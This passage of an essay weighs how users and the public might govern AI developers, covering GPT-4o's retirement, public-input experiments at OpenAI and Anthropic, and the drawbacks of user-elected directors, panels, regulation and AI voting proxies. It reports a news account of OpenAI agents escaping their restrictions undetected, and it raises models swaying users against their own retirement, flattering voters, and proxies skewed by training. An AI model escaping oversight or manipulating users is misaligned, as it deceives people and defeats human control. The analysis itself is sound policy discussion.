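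OpenAI retired the model anyway. The first protest had surprised the company, but by the second it believed it had adequate replacements and had few users left to lose. Protest can evidently win a delay and some changes to the next product, but users could not make OpenAI keep GPT-4o once the company was ready to retire it.

The 0.1% figure also has a denominator problem like those in board elections. It appears to be a share of all users, but OpenAI had restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, so most users may not have been able to choose it. A user-elected director could have asked for the share among subscribers, or argued for more than two weeks' notice, even if most of the board did not share users' affection for the old model.

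### What the companies asked the public

Both companies have also asked people what they want before there was anything to protest. In 2023 OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme funded ten teams to test ways of gathering public views on model behaviour. The Odyssean Institute, which designs its own method of public deliberation, objected that the programme was purely advisory and looked rather like market research.

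The same year, Anthropic used public input to train a model in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. The company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 American adults what rules a chatbot should follow. Participants could propose short statements and vote on other people's, and they produced 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers turned the statements with broad support into a constitution, roughly half of which overlapped with Anthropic's own. They then trained one research model on each constitution. The model trained on the public's version showed less social bias on a standard test and otherwise performed about as well.

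When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in 2024, it credited the experiment with one principle added to its constitution, on respect for disability rights. It otherwise kept its own constitution rather than adopting the public's. The change was small, but most consultations produce no traceable change.

The Odyssean Institute thought the participants had too little context. One of the participants' statements was "AI should be more convenient", which gives a developer little guidance. The institute also pointed out that the constitution affected only part of the training, so participants had to accept the rest of the model as it was.

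OpenAI's later study asked people to react to examples instead of writing rules. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes the steps:

1. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English.
2. Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people disagree about the ideal answer. They ranked four possible answers to each and explained their choices.
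3. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. The participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.
4. Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec.
5. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some of the proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility.

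The 80% figure probably overstates people's agreement with the Model Spec somewhat. As OpenAI acknowledged, the model applying the rules had been trained on human preference data, so its judgments may have matched people's partly for that reason. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI updated its guidance on political content after the study. Participants could not check whether the final proposals matched what they had meant, and OpenAI said it was less likely to adopt changes to its highest-level rules.

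Each experiment reached people who would never have stood for a board or joined a protest. But OpenAI chose the prompts, and each company decided what to do with the answers. The experiments were also limited in when they sought input. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that research on public input focuses on model development and rarely covers what happens once people are using the models. Both disputes over GPT-4o began at that later stage.

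### Who would be on the electoral roll

More than a billion people use AI, and a developer holding an election would have to decide which of its users could vote. Giving every account a vote would give extra votes to people with several accounts and exclude those who use the model through another company's product. Limiting the vote to subscribers would make voters easier to identify, but would favour people in rich countries. It would be even harder to decide who should vote on behalf of business customers. If an employer pays for 50,000 accounts, giving the employer the vote would exclude the people who use the model. Giving its employees the vote would allow the employer to tell them how to vote, as many companies in Japan did in ICANN's 2000 election.

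Developers may not know which users are adults. OpenAI has introduced software that predicts whether a user is under 18. Its predictions may be good enough for choosing safety settings, but an electoral roll would need firmer evidence of age.

Fake voters would be a greater threat to these elections than they were to ICANN's or Wikimedia's. An activity threshold like Wikimedia's would offer little protection, because someone could use AI agents to open thousands of accounts and hold ordinary conversations on each for months before the vote. The developer could not simply exclude accounts that agents use, because many real customers also use agents.

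Checking each voter's passport or bank account would stop most duplicate votes, but it would exclude people without the right documents. Many users would also not want to give a passport to a company that already has their private conversations. An independent body could check identities and tell the developer only how many valid votes each candidate received. This would be expensive, but it is probably the minimum safeguard if a seat matters enough for anyone to want to rig the election.

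### How few votes would win

Suppose a developer's billion eligible users elect three directors at once by single transferable vote. If turnout is 0.067%, as it was in Facebook's last vote on its rules, 670,000 people vote. A candidate needs just over a quarter of the ballots, or 167,501 votes, about one for every 6,000 eligible users.

Suppose that a million of the billion users are devoted to an old model. That is 0.1%, the same share that still chose GPT-4o each day in January 2026. Even if none of them would otherwise have voted, 223,334 of them, fewer than a quarter, could guarantee themselves a seat, because their ballots would raise the total to 893,334 and the quota to 223,334. At Wikimedia's 2021 turnout of 10%, the quota would be about 25 million, and a million people could not win a seat on their own.

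People who openly campaign to keep a product they value, and elect a director who agrees with them, are using a user seat as intended, so this would not necessarily be capture. They would get only one of the three seats, and their director would still have to persuade colleagues who had to pay for running the old model.

But an AI model can influence its own electorate in a way that domain names could not. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model built for emotional warmth can influence people to oppose its retirement. On this view, users' attachment is itself a safety problem, and an election would turn it into votes. That seems too dismissive of people who had good practical reasons to prefer GPT-4o, but a developer could plausibly gain loyal voters by making its model more flattering. Many voters would also ask the model which candidate to choose.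 Its answers would need independent testing before every election, since a slight bias repeated to millions of people could decide the result.

### People who are not users

An AI model can harm people who have never used it, such as when someone uses it to write scams, impersonate a neighbour or flood a political debate. OpenAI gave a related reason for not adopting everything its survey participants wanted. The participants had judged one conversation at a time, and an answer that looks harmless on its own could help with political manipulation if millions of people asked for it.

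A user seat could make this worse, since users benefit from a permissive model while other people may bear much of the harm. The law provides some protection because Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, has to balance its investors' interests with its stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. A user-elected director would have to do the same, but only users could vote that director out.

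Some people also have no real choice about whether AI affects them. *The urban right to AI* (2026), a dissertation on AI in public spaces, sorts forms of governance into four tiers. In some, residents are end users or people whom officials only consult. In another, communities have formal authority through, for example, citizens' assemblies and enforceable rights to audit a system. A resident whose city installs an AI system has as much at stake as a subscriber, but would not be on any developer's customer list.

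### What a director could see, and how evaluators could help

A user-elected director would need to know about unreleased models, failed tests and changes to training. Directors have a legal right to inspect company records, but reading a test report does not let them run the model and try something the testers did not think of, and most directors would not know what to try. A user-elected trustee at Anthropic might have less access than a director, because the trustee's rights would depend on the trust agreement, which is reportedly not public.

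Outside evaluators have skills most directors lack. The nonprofit METR, for example, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic intends to embed outside evaluators in the company even if its competitors do not. OpenAI has both outsiders and its own staff probe its most advanced models for harmful behaviour before release.

Some problems are hard to find even from inside a company. Dmytro Syzov (2026), on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, described a series of incidents in which OpenAI's agents had escaped their restrictions and gone beyond the company's computer systems without its researchers' knowledge. A part-time director would have had little chance of uncovering the incidents alone, and a duty of confidentiality might have prevented the director from telling users.

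Evaluators depend on a company's continued consent unless a law requires it to admit them, and users learn little from their work if the company can stop them publishing it. Evaluators also have no vote, so the board could release a model they had reported to be unsafe. Their work would still greatly help a user-elected director, who could read the full reports and question the evaluators without going through management.

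### Elected seats and the alternatives

Unlike the surveys, an elected seat gives users a representative who remains after the company has received their answers. OpenAI's participants never learned directly why it had refused particular proposals. A director could ask for the reasons, propose different wording and raise the matter again the following year, much as Andy Mueller-Maguhn got small but lasting changes into ICANN's bylaws. Users could also vote out a director who stopped pursuing their concerns.

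The boards of ICANN and the OSI called off their own elections, which is the best reason to doubt that a user-elected seat at an AI company would last. The company might do the same after users elected somebody who wanted to delay a profitable model. Founders who control a majority of shareholder votes have little reason to create a seat they cannot remove, so a secure seat would probably need protection in law, as worker directors have in Germany.

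**Panels chosen by lot** avoid campaigns. An organiser invites people at random, balances those who accept by characteristics such as age and region, and has them hear from experts before they decide. Devoted users cannot pack the panel, and people who never use AI are as likely to be invited as anyone else. The Collective Intelligence Project has proposed such councils to settle trade-offs that a survey can only identify, such as how far a model should go in helping adults with risky choices.

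Panels are weaker after they give their answer, because the members go home and somebody else decides what their recommendation means. A panel chosen by a company would be in the same position as the advisory Driver Board at The Drivers Cooperative, but it would have less time to learn and nobody to complain on its behalf a year later. The company could commit to accepting the panel's answer to a narrow question, but neither OpenAI's survey nor Anthropic's experiment included such a commitment.

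Appointed experts have the advantage when a decision depends on technical evidence. Christiano founded a research organisation that works on aligning AI with human interests and has evaluated advanced models for the US government. Syzov reports that when Christiano joined the board, he wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. This suggests that a board will sometimes appoint someone who disagrees with it. Syzov also reports that Christiano's committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model.

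A board that chooses its own critics also decides which criticisms it will hear. Wikimedia's trustees and the OSI's directors kept challengers out for reasons that seemed sensible to them. Experts can know a technology deeply without knowing what its users or neighbours want. An expert on catastrophic risk, for example, may have no particular view on whether a lonely person should lose a familiar chatbot at two weeks' notice, and users who think this matters cannot replace the expert.

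**Public regulation** can reach every developer, protect people who are not customers, and compel companies to hand over evidence. California's attorney general had more influence over the .org sale than At-Large did. The attorneys general of California and Delaware spent about a year reviewing OpenAI's restructuring and obtained commitments on how the Foundation would govern the company. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, quoted by the Odyssean Institute, argues that participation in AI decisions is costly and "morally myopic", and that making existing government institutions more democratic would be better.

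Regulators are better at stopping a particular deal or requiring a test than at deciding how a chatbot should talk. A sensible rule against flattery would have been hard to write before April 2025, and the update that caused the excessive flattery lasted only a few days. Governments also have their own interest in what models tell citizens about politics. People may also be no better at getting officials' attention than companies'. *Lost in Translation* (2025) argues that policymakers are not really listening to citizens' concerns about AI and need to rethink when and how they ask about them.

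**AI proxies** would learn each user's views, read the proposals and vote on the user's behalf, and the user could step in whenever a question seemed important. This could greatly raise participation, since users would not have to read a 40-page behaviour document themselves. It could also let users vote on individual rules instead of choosing one person to decide everything for three years.

But many of the proxies would run on models from the company whose conduct was in question. Japanese employers had to email voting instructions to their staff in 2000, and the staff could see them. A developer could change how millions of proxies voted through a training update without anyone noticing, including the developer. OpenAI's collective alignment study also gives some evidence that models miss what people care about. In one conversation, a human researcher recognised that participants would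 want the model to infer suicidal intent from indirect signs, but the automated method overlooked this. The company warned that its automated results could change with the underlying model, which would be alarming if models were voting for people.

AI could help with less risk if people still cast their own votes. *Lost in Translation* suggests using it to explain technical language to the public and to help officials make sense of large numbers of comments. A user could have one model summarise the candidates' records and a competing company's model check the summary.
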